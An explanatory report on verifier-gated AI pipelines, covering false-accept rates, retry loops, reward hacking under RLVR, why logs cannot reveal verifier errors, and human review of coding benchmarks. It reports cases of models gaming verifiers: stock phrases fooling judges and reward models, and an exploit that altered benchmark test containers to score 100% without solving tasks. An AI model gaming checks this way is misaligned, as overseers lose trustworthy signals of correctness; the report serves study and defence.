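# Independent Checks on Correctness for AI Pipelines Controlled by Automated Verifiers

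## What a verifier-gated pipeline is and what counts as an independent signal

In a verifier-gated pipeline, an AI system called the generator produces candidate outputs, and an automated check called the verifier accepts or rejects each one. The verifier can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or another model that scores answers. The pipeline releases an output, rewards it, or trains on it only if the verifier accepts it.

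Developers like this arrangement because the check takes few resources and nobody has to read every output. But verifiers make mistakes. When a verifier accepts a wrong output, the pipeline treats it like a correct one, so catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the verifier. A lot of evidence that seems to come from outside actually depends on the verifier.

### Where the gates stand

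Some gates choose among several attempts at the same task at run time. Anthropic used one when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems taken from real issues in open-source software. The model solved 77.2% of the problems with one attempt at each. For a higher score, Anthropic sampled several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible regression tests (which check that old behaviour still works), and had an internal scoring model choose from the rest. This raised the score to 82.0%. On the other 18% of problems, the gate still did not select a patch that passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The coding agent Trae filters patches in a similar way. Its developers warn that a wrong patch can pass every regression test and a correct one may fail some, but they keep the filter because patches that passed were more likely to be correct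 in their experiments.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts the gate inside training, where the verifier supplies the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The verifier compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm in DeepSeek-R1 then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more likely. If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, one of them wrongly, all three score about +1.29 and the five rejected ones about −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the wrong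 answer as strongly as each of the two right ones.

A gate can also control a release or a code merge. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one for Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. Over 11 days in May 2026, he had instances of the model Claude port 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to the language Rust. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million assertions, was written in TypeScript, so it could test both versions. The Claude instances worked through the failing tests, with one proposing a fix, two reviewing it and another applying it. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and early on 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms. The port was merged into Bun's main branch that day, according to a personal blog post,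 *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*. A day later, someone opened an issue reporting that the new code failed a check with Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs, meaning operations whose result the language does not guarantee. The failure points to a kind of defect that the test suite had missed, though it does not prove that any user would see a fault.

### Acceptance and correctness

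Every output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the verifier accepts it and whether it does its job. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 570 | 80 | 650 |
| Verifier rejects | 30 | 320 | 350 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

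The 80 outputs in the upper middle cell are accepted errors, meaning the verifier accepts them although they fail the intended task. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 80 of 400, or 20%. The accepted-error share is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 80 of 650, or 12.3%.

A user of the pipeline cares about the accepted-error share, and that number depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. If *b* is the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false-accept rate, then

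accepted-error share = (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If a better generator produces 900 correct outputs in 1,000, the same verifier accepts 855 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so only 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong. On a hard task where only 100 outputs in 1,000 are correct, it accepts 95 correct outputs and 180 wrong ones, so 65.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. The verifier's false-accept rate is 20% in both cases.

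Both quantities have other names in the literature. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls the false-accept rate the "false-positive rate". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls an accepted error a "hack" and the accepted-error share the "hacked share". "Accepted error" is clearer than "false positive", whose meaning depends on what the check is looking for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a false positive is an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of AI tools for economic theory, the verifier tries to break proofs, so a false positive is an unfounded objection to correct mathematics, and the dangerous error, missing a real flaw, is a false negative.

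Rejecting the 30 correct outputs mostly wastes time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that in a loop that regenerates until an output passes, these rejections reduce throughput but don't affect the correctness of the output that passes. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, which keeps their mathematics simple.

### How verifiers go wrong

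A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the hand-written tests in SWE-bench are often too thin, so patches pass without fixing the underlying issue. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to remove adjacent pairs from a list to maximise a score. One candidate program passes the benchmark's whole test suite, but a newly generated input shows that it is wrong.

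Careful screening reduces this problem but doesn't end it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and eliminated 68.3% of them, and that SWE-bench Verified drew its 500 tasks from the rest. A year later, 26 of the 500 (about 5%) still had tests that accepted wrong patches. A determined search would probably find more. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker, allowed several tries, got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

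A check can also be thorough but test the wrong thing, because its specification differs from what people wanted. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems with formal specifications, includes a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, with −1 meaning "absent". The original specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Proof checkers have the same weakness. Lean, for example, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, some of which are statements so vacuous that proving them is meaningless. For agents that act in the world, the missing requirement may be in a policy document. Zhang and colleagues describe a refund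 that requires confirmation beforehand and a report afterwards, neither of which the task text mentions.

Where developers have no test and no formal statement, they often use a language model as the judge, and certain text can mislead it. Some judges have approved a response that contained only a colon. In one study summarised in Gupta and Joshi's survey, single symbols and stock openers raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but Gupta and Joshi add that larger judges are not reliably safer. Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. On a set of mathematics problems, a model-based verifier produced 33.6% false positives, while a rule-based answer checker produced none but had 10.4% false negatives.

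A verifier's blind spot consists of the kinds of error it reliably fails to catch. People who build verifiers are not especially good at seeing it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a project that revives old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in the project's own verifier suite. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 admitted incorrect work. In all but one case, the project team had at first blamed the model.

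### What makes a signal independent

An out-of-band signal is evidence about correctness that does not come from the verifier and that nobody optimises the generator to satisfy. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It draws on different evidence from the verifier's.
2. The generator can neither write it nor alter it.
3. Nobody trains the generator, or selects or reworks its outputs, to satisfy it.

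Different evidence matters because two checks that read the same misleading material can make the same mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026), a study of code generation, plants a false premise in the generator's prompt and has a verifier write extra tests. The verifier gets the prompt with the false premise in the "dirty" setting and the original task in the "clean" setting. A dirty verifier may well write tests for the wrong problem, and a program that solves the wrong problem will pass them. The software-revival team had a similar problem and concluded that expected results copied from an implementation test nothing, and that somebody has to work them out by hand.

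An agent's own record of its work is the evidence it can fake most easily. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so their system compares the database before and after, and the result overrides anything the agent wrote. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on AI agents that build proof-checking software, has a stricter rule that an agent's evidence about its own work does not count. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state, re-runs every check and compares the resulting binaries bit for bit. This precaution is justified, because Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. It worked because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify.

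The condition about optimisation is the easiest to violate by accident. Bun's test suite was a sensible gate, but after days of rework aimed at its failures, a pass was partly evidence that the code was right and partly a result of the loop continuing until the tests passed. Miri's verdict was informative because the port failed, so it can't have been reworked until Miri passed. If the developers now fix the code until Miri reports no errors, Miri becomes part of the gate, and a clean result is weaker evidence of correctness than it would have been before. Training applies much stronger optimisation pressure and can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises the verifier's score while failing the intended task.

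If the same verifier runs again on the 80 accepted errors from the table, a deterministic test suite will accept all 80 again. A judging model with some randomness might catch a few. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives each wrong output its own chance of passing, and outputs whose chance is close to 1 will usually pass repeated runs too. A 20% false-accept rate therefore can't be assumed to leave only 16 of the 80 after a second run, because that calculation gives every wrong output the same 20% chance each time. A second run is not an independent signal because it uses the same evidence.

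A reviewer that is a similar model to the author is partly independent. Sumner's reviewers were separate instances of Claude that saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real bugs in code that compiled cleanly, including memory that the program would have freed twice. But the author and reviewers were the same kind of model, so the review would miss a misconception they shared. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) states that using a second model does not establish independence, and *Theorist Toolbox* concedes that its protocol would not detect a flawed lemma shared by proposer and verifier. The Bun workflows also revised code in response to the reviewers, which made the reviewers' approval another target to optimize for.

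An expert's spot check does better. A specialist draws some of the 650 accepted outputs at random and works through each one from the original request. This produces new evidence, the generator cannot change the verdict, and nobody is optimising against the results as long as they aren't used for selection or reward. The check still deserves only "mostly passes", because a specialist who leans on the generator's own explanation is using evidence the generator wrote, and a model trained on human approval has already been rewarded for looking right to people. An audit is a check of a chosen output against a trusted judgement of correctness made outside the verifier.

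Four kinds of signal can meet the conditions well enough to be useful. In human review, people who know the task judge the outputs, as when the research organisation METR (2026) paid maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written patches. Provenance is a hard-to-forge record of where an output and its evidence came from and how they were made, such as the signed records used to decide whether a release goes ahead in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026). Disagreement among checkers flags outputs that get different verdicts from differently built tests or models. A held-out test is one its owners keep from the generator and from the verifier used for selection or training, as Anthropic did with the hidden SWE-bench tests when it chose among patches. Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the accepted errors that remain after every available check.

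## Why the verifier's own records cannot reveal its errors

A pipeline's log holds the prompts, the outputs and the verifier's verdict on each output. In the running example, the log shows 650 acceptances but does not show that 80 of them are wrong, because the verifier gave those 80 the same verdict as the 570 correct ones. The number of retries, the trend in the reward and other statistics computed over the whole log do not reliably reveal the errors either, because retrying and training can both raise the accepted-error share while the numbers in the log improve.

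### Retrying until something passes

Many pipelines let the generator try again after a rejection and stop at the first acceptance. Let *c* be the chance that one attempt produces a correct output that the verifier accepts, and *h* the chance that it produces a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The loop ends with a wrong output on attempt *k* if the verifier rejects the first *k* − 1 attempts and then accepts a wrong one, which has probability (1 − *c* − *h*)^(*k* − 1) × *h*. Summing over all *k* gives

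accepted-error share = *h* / (*c* + *h*).

The number of attempts has dropped out. Retrying eventually produces an accepted output for every task, but that output is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first try. (The formula assumes that *c* and *h* stay the same from one attempt to the next. A loop that shows the generator its test failures will change both as it goes.)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of attempts are correct, then *c* is 0.60, *h* is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, and 3.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. If only 1% of attempts are correct, then *c* is 0.01, *h* is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, and 83% of accepted outputs are wrong.

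Retrying raises the accepted-error share when a pipeline has a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are the 60% kind and half are the 1% kind. With one attempt per task, the hard tasks seldom pass, so they contribute few outputs and the accepted-error share is about 10%. If the pipeline retries until every task passes, half of the accepted outputs come from hard tasks, and the share rises to 43% while the completion rate in the log rises to 100%.

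The log's one useful hint is the number of attempts. The hard tasks take about 17 attempts on average and the easy ones fewer than two. But suppose a task passes on 6% of attempts. That could happen because the generator is right 6% of the time and the verifier makes no mistakes, or because the generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 20. The log would look the same in both cases.

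Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying. Retrying cannot lower the chance that an accepted output is wrong, so extra compute cannot raise accuracy above a certain ceiling. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with limited tests, a model's false-positive rate was strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single attempt. They conclude that no amount of retrying lets a weak model catch up with a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized accepted errors, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The same problem occurs in mathematics, where *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual marking that persisted as the number of samples changed. False positives were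 more common on harder benchmarks.

When a system picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, the verifier's score can keep rising while the true quality of the chosen candidate falls. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier scored *N* candidate programs and the system kept the one with the highest score. That score rose up to *N* = 2,048, but the chosen program's true reward started at 0.079, peaked near *N* = 512 and then fell to 0.104. When the verifier ran the programs instead, true reward climbed steadily to 0.831. Searching more candidates gives the system more chances to pick one that the learned verifier overrates, and an operator who watched only the score would have missed the decline.

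### When training makes accepted errors more common

Unlike retrying, training changes the generator, and with it the values of *c* and *h*. In RLVR, the expected reward is the overall chance of acceptance, so if the model replaces some correct answers with accepted errors and the acceptance rate stays the same, the expected reward does not change.

Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the accepted-error share grows. They treat training as a smooth process in which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. They divide outputs into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each group has a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Write **g** for the vector of the correct answers, **w** for that of the accepted errors and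 **r** for that of the rejected answers, and let *q* be the accepted-error share. Then *q* grows at a given moment exactly when

(**w** − **g**) · (**g** − **r**) + *q*‖**w** − **g**‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call *q*‖**w** − **g**‖² the "hack bias". Accepted errors earn reward, so training pulls the model towards them in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. The hack bias is never negative and, other things being equal, it grows with that share.

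The product (**w** − **g**) · (**g** − **r**) is the "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. For example, correct programs might differ from rejected ones mainly in how they handle the inputs in the test suite, while the accepted errors handle only those inputs. A step towards handling the tested inputs then helps the accepted errors most. If leakage is negative enough, it outweighs the hack bias and the share of accepted errors shrinks.

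In the simplest case, the model has one prompt and three possible answers, one in each group, with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Training then increases the accepted-error share exactly when the accepted error is more probable than the correct answer. In the running example, 57% of all outputs are accepted correct answers and 8% are accepted errors, so training would reduce that share. On the hard task mix, the same verifier yields 9.5% accepted correct answers and 18% accepted errors, so training would increase it. This is only an illustration, because real models share parameters across many prompts and answers, but it shows that the verifier's false-accept rate alone does not determine whether the share grows.

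A model can also be getting better while a growing share of its accepted answers are wrong. If acceptance rises from 65% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 12.3% to 20%, accepted correct answers go up from 57% to 64% of all outputs. If that share rises to 35% instead, they fall to 52%. Moya and colleagues show that correctness declines when the loss from the shift towards errors exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. In small artificial problems, they saw both outcomes while the reward increased. Correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were errors at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

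Moya and colleagues then tried a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task in which it had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that got those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. These figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers designed the task to encourage this error and had already trained the model on examples of it. They do show that the reward can approach its maximum while nearly all the answers are wrong.

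### Different worlds, same log

Moya and colleagues also prove three limits on what anyone can get out of the log. The proofs rest on a thought experiment.

Suppose all 650 accepted outputs are correct in world A, but 80 of them are wrong in world B. Both worlds start from the same model and use the same generator, verifier, training algorithm and random seeds, so they draw the same first prompt and sample the same output. The verifier returns the same verdict in both, because it has no access to whether the output is actually correct. The training update is therefore the same, and so is the next output. This continues until training ends, so the two worlds produce identical logs.

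An alarm computed from the log therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, so it either misses the errors in world B or raises a false alarm in world A. If the alarm involves some randomness, it is equally likely to go off in both worlds.

Even if the developers know that some accepted outputs are wrong, no monitor can use the log to identify them with certainty. Consider a world C that reverses the labels from world B, so that the 80 outputs are correct and the 570 are wrong. The log is again the same, so any label a monitor gives to an accepted output is right in one of worlds B and C and wrong in the other.

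Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for making errors rarer without making correct answers rarer, which does not require finding individual errors. No correction to training that uses only the log can guarantee this in both world B and world C. A correction that reduces the 80 outputs and preserves the 570 would be exactly right in world B, but in world C it would suppress the correct answers and preserve the errors. The usual safeguard of penalising the model for moving away from its starting point does not solve this problem, because the penalty limits how far the chance of an accepted error can move but not whether it rises or falls.

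Better logging would not help, because Moya and colleagues already let the observer see the model's parameters, output probabilities and gradients, and query the same verifier further.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, that it stays fixed during training, and that the observer has no prior knowledge of which outputs are correct. False rejections hardly affect the three limits, because they make even more worlds consistent with the log, and A, B and C are still among them. They do complicate the correction that Moya and colleagues build from audits. Without false rejections, any fall in accepted errors at a constant acceptance rate means an equal rise in correct answers, but with them, total correctness can fall anyway because the correct answers that the verifier rejects may become rarer.

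Real verifiers change because developers add tests during training, and the growth condition doesn't cover that. Whether the three limits still apply depends on where the change comes from. If a script revises the verifier using only the log, it makes the same revision in worlds A and B, and the logs still match. But an engineer who knows the task and notices a gap can add a test based on knowledge that isn't in the log, and that test can give different results in the two worlds.

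The argument depends mostly on the assumption about prior knowledge. For many tasks, anyone who understood the task would dismiss world C as absurd. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as judge in which 94.26% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Anyone who read a few lines of those logs would have known that something was wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no guarantee can hold in every possible world, but they acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task.

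A reader can therefore find errors in the log, but only by using knowledge of the task that comes from outside the verifier. Detectors that read a model's internals also need outside knowledge, because the parameters are already part of the record and somebody has to supply the link between an internal pattern and a wrong answer. Put this way, the theorem is close to common sense, but it is still useful because people easily treat a rising reward or a high pass rate as evidence of correctness.

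A pipeline can also deliver many errors that look like good answers, and these are much harder to spot than empty outputs.

### A dashboard that stayed near 3%

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a cascade, which saves money by sending every question first to a cheap model called the student. Another model, the verifier, judges the student's answer. If the verifier accepts the answer, the user gets it. Otherwise, a stronger model called the teacher writes a replacement. In the version they tested, the pipeline then retrains the student on the teacher's replacements, in the hope that it will need less help in the next round.

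Measuring errors required tasks with known answers and a verifier that couldn't see those answers. The tasks were school-level word problems (GSM8K) and the harder part of a competition mathematics set (MATH). The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers were OpenAI models. The answer key was used only to measure errors.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the false-accept rate on the word problems rose from 0.12 for the smallest student to 0.55 for the one with 14 billion parameters, though the rates for the three largest students were within the margin of error of each other. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study, in which the share of wrong answers caught by a verifier without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger.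 Stronger students also tend to make fewer mistakes, so a higher false-accept rate does not necessarily mean that users get more wrong answers. But it does mean that a false-accept rate measured on an old generator is a poor guide to the rate on a new one.

A better verifier caught more errors but reduced the saving. On the hard mathematics problems, with a student of 7 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Because it also accepted a few wrong answers, the correct answers it rejected came to about 9% of the total. Rejected questions went to the expensive teacher model, and sending nearly half of all questions there eliminated much of the saving.

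Rajput and colleagues ran the retraining loop on the word problems with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The error rate of the answers that users received stayed near 3% in every round when judged by the verifier, but ranged from 14% to 32% when judged by the answer key. The retraining had made the student worse, while a copy without retraining stayed near 13%. In principle, a worsening student should also make the verifier call on the teacher more often, which an operator might notice. But harder questions would have the same effect, and the number of rejections doesn't show how many errors the verifier missed.

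This was a single training run, so the changes from round to round could differ in another. The gap between the two error rates is less likely to be an accident, since their 95% intervals did not overlap from the first retraining round on. The student models and the cheap verifier date from 2024, so the exact rates will differ for current models. All three authors work at AltSlate Labs, a company that has published its code and data so that others can repeat the measurements.

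Rajput and colleagues also work out what would happen if retraining did improve the student. The loop trains the student only on rejected answers, so it directly reduces only the errors that the verifier catches. If the student starts with error rate *e* and the verifier with false-accept rate *f*, the error rate that users experience should level off at about *e* × *f* or somewhat below, however many rounds the loop runs. In the running example, that is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8% of all outputs. The rate can be lower because learning to avoid the errors that the verifier catches may also fix some that it accepts.

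This floor is a plausible prediction, but nobody has yet observed it in a real cascade. No real student improved, so the researchers could test it only in a simulation with a simple classifier. In that simulation, *e* × *f* was 33.4%, and the delivered error levelled off at 24.9% while the simulated dashboard showed 4.6%. They admit that the simulation's design nearly guarantees a floor, because outputs from the verifier's blind spot never enter the training data.

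### Reward gains with no gain in ability

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, sometimes along with the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used these scores as the only reward when they trained a small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The paper summarises the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines two different failures. With a verifier from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With a verifier from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped solving problems and answered with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned a high reward because the Qwen verifier looks for the first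 wrong step, and the sentence contains no wrong steps.

The Skywork failure would be harder to spot by eye, because the model still wrote elaborate solutions. Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style. Accuracy was close to zero from the start, so the experiment shows that a model can earn a high reward without having the skill, not that training destroys the skill.

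Training against a flawed verifier does not always cause this much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks from the MBPP programming problems, having registered the main comparison and its pass mark before collecting the data. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred generated tests per task. The experiment used five random seeds, with 400 training steps each.

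The copy with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On tasks that neither copy had trained on, scored with the larger set of tests, it was 0.20 points behind, and the statistical upper bound on its disadvantage was 0.75 points. The weak tests had inflated the reward but done little measurable harm to the model. Nobody could have learned from the log of the original tests alone that the extra reward didn't reflect better performance, because finding that out required the larger set.

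Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. Only about 48% were actually wrong (with an interval from 36% to 61%). The other cases included faults in the larger set, such as tests that rejected correct code, so an extra test suite can also be wrong. These rewarded failures did not become more common over the 400 steps, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Training seems to have kept existing errors without teaching new ones. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

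### Why some training tolerates a noisy verifier

There is also evidence that RLVR still works well when the verifier is often wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with some probability, flipped every pass and fail in the test results for a whole group of responses to the same prompt. At noise rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean results, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. At 40% it dropped substantially. The intervals are wide, and at 20% noise they allow a loss of up to 2.9 points.

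The training algorithm compares responses within a group, so flipping the verifier's verdict on every response in the group reverses the sign of each response's advantage, the quantity that makes it more or less likely. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times its noise-free value. At 20% noise, it keeps the right sign and 60% of its size, and at 50% it is zero. Flipping the verdicts on single responses seemed to do more harm, though Plesner and colleagues had only one or two runs for most of those comparisons.

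*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general account based on *J*, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus its false-accept rate. If *J* is positive, the model learns, and noise mainly slows it down. If *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate its outputs. The verifier in the running example has *J* = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so on this account training should succeed, but more slowly.

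If the verifier's errors are random, training favors correct answers over many updates. Suppose correct answers pass 95% of the time, and each wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of passing every time it appears. Correct answers then earn reward much more reliably than any particular wrong answer. Now suppose the verifier always accepts a certain fifth of the wrong answers and always rejects the rest. The false-accept rate is still 20% and *J* is still 0.75, but the wrong answers in that fifth earn reward every time, slightly more often than correct answers do.

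*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors of this kind on simple arithmetic tasks and found all three outcomes named in its title. Neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted well which one would occur. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python", against 85.6% with a clean one. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The outcome depends on whether the model can find the trigger and how reliably the verifier rewards it.

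The effect of a verifier's errors may also depend on how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. They changed only how many problems shared that wrong answer, so the false-accept rate stayed the same. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but raised it to an average of 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. Because the problems share the model's parameters, accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Whether errors grew or shrank overall depended on the learning rate.

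Li and colleagues hypothesize that this explains why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the cases above fairly well. Copying the hint in the digit task and opening with "Thought Process:" are tricks that work on nearly every prompt. In Zhang's experiment, the wrong programs were specific to their tasks, and in the most persistent case all 55 of them were different. But results from a model with about 100,000 parameters are weak evidence about large models.

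Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not represent persistent blind spots, so their result does not contradict the collapses. Developers would need to know which kind of error their own verifier makes, but they cannot work out even the error rates from the log. Cai and colleagues can correct training for random errors, but only if those rates are known. The 65% acceptance rate in the running example could equally come from a perfect verifier and a generator that is right 65% of the time. Plesner and colleagues knew that their noise had done little harm because they scored every model with the uncorrupted tests, and they could not have checked this with the noisy verifier alone.

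## Human review: what reviewers catch and how many outputs to check

Reviewers who understand the task can check a random sample of the accepted outputs to estimate how many are wrong and identify what kinds of error the verifier misses. Reviewers make mistakes too, so the estimate has to account for their error rates as well as sampling error.

### Running a review

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who choose their own outputs tend to pick ones that look odd or quick to check, and those may be wrong more or less often than the rest. Somebody should draw the sample with a random number generator, and the reviewers should check every output in it, including the tedious ones.

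Reviewers shouldn't see the verifier's verdict, because people who know that a program passed its tests may look less carefully for faults. The sample should include some rejected outputs, so that reviewers can't infer the verdict from knowing that every output was accepted. Reviewers' labels on the rejected outputs also show how often the verifier rejects correct work.

Two recent reviews hid part of this information. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public coding tasks. Engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they used the analysis from OpenAI's automated pipeline. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) without being told whether a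 person or a model had written them. But METR told them that the pull requests had passed an automated grader, because they couldn't run their usual tests on old versions of the code. Knowing this may have made them more lenient. Neither organisation repeated its review with the information visible, so these two cases don't show how much hiding it helps.

Each reviewer needs the original request and a way to test the output, such as a working copy of the program. Only reading the output is risky because a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation. To guard against this, a reviewer can work out what a correct output should do before reading the generator's explanation, then try inputs that the generator never received.

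The reviewer then records a label and a reason. METR's form had fields for the decision (accept or request changes), the main reason for any rejection, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence from 1 to 10. The reason matters because a maintainer may reject a working patch for clumsy style, so only some rejections are accepted errors in the sense used here.

A second reviewer should label a share of the outputs without seeing the first label, and a third person should settle any disagreement. OpenAI had five engineers review each task and escalated disagreements. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which gives reviewers a reason not to rush.

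### What reviewers found in coding benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description didn't, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

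Most of these flaws make the tests reject correct patches, so the audit provides little evidence about how often tests accept wrong ones. OpenAI's selection made this likely, because it audited only problems that seemed hard, and a test that accepts wrong patches makes a problem look easy. That selection also means the 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362 problems in the benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had independently reviewed each of them in 2024 to remove such flaws.

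After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it later examined that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. The engineers judged 249 to be broken. The biggest difference concerned tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Nobody independently settled which group was right, and neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

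In METR's study, four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and these are clear errors that the tests accepted. Others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and whether those count as errors depends on what the task was supposed to include.

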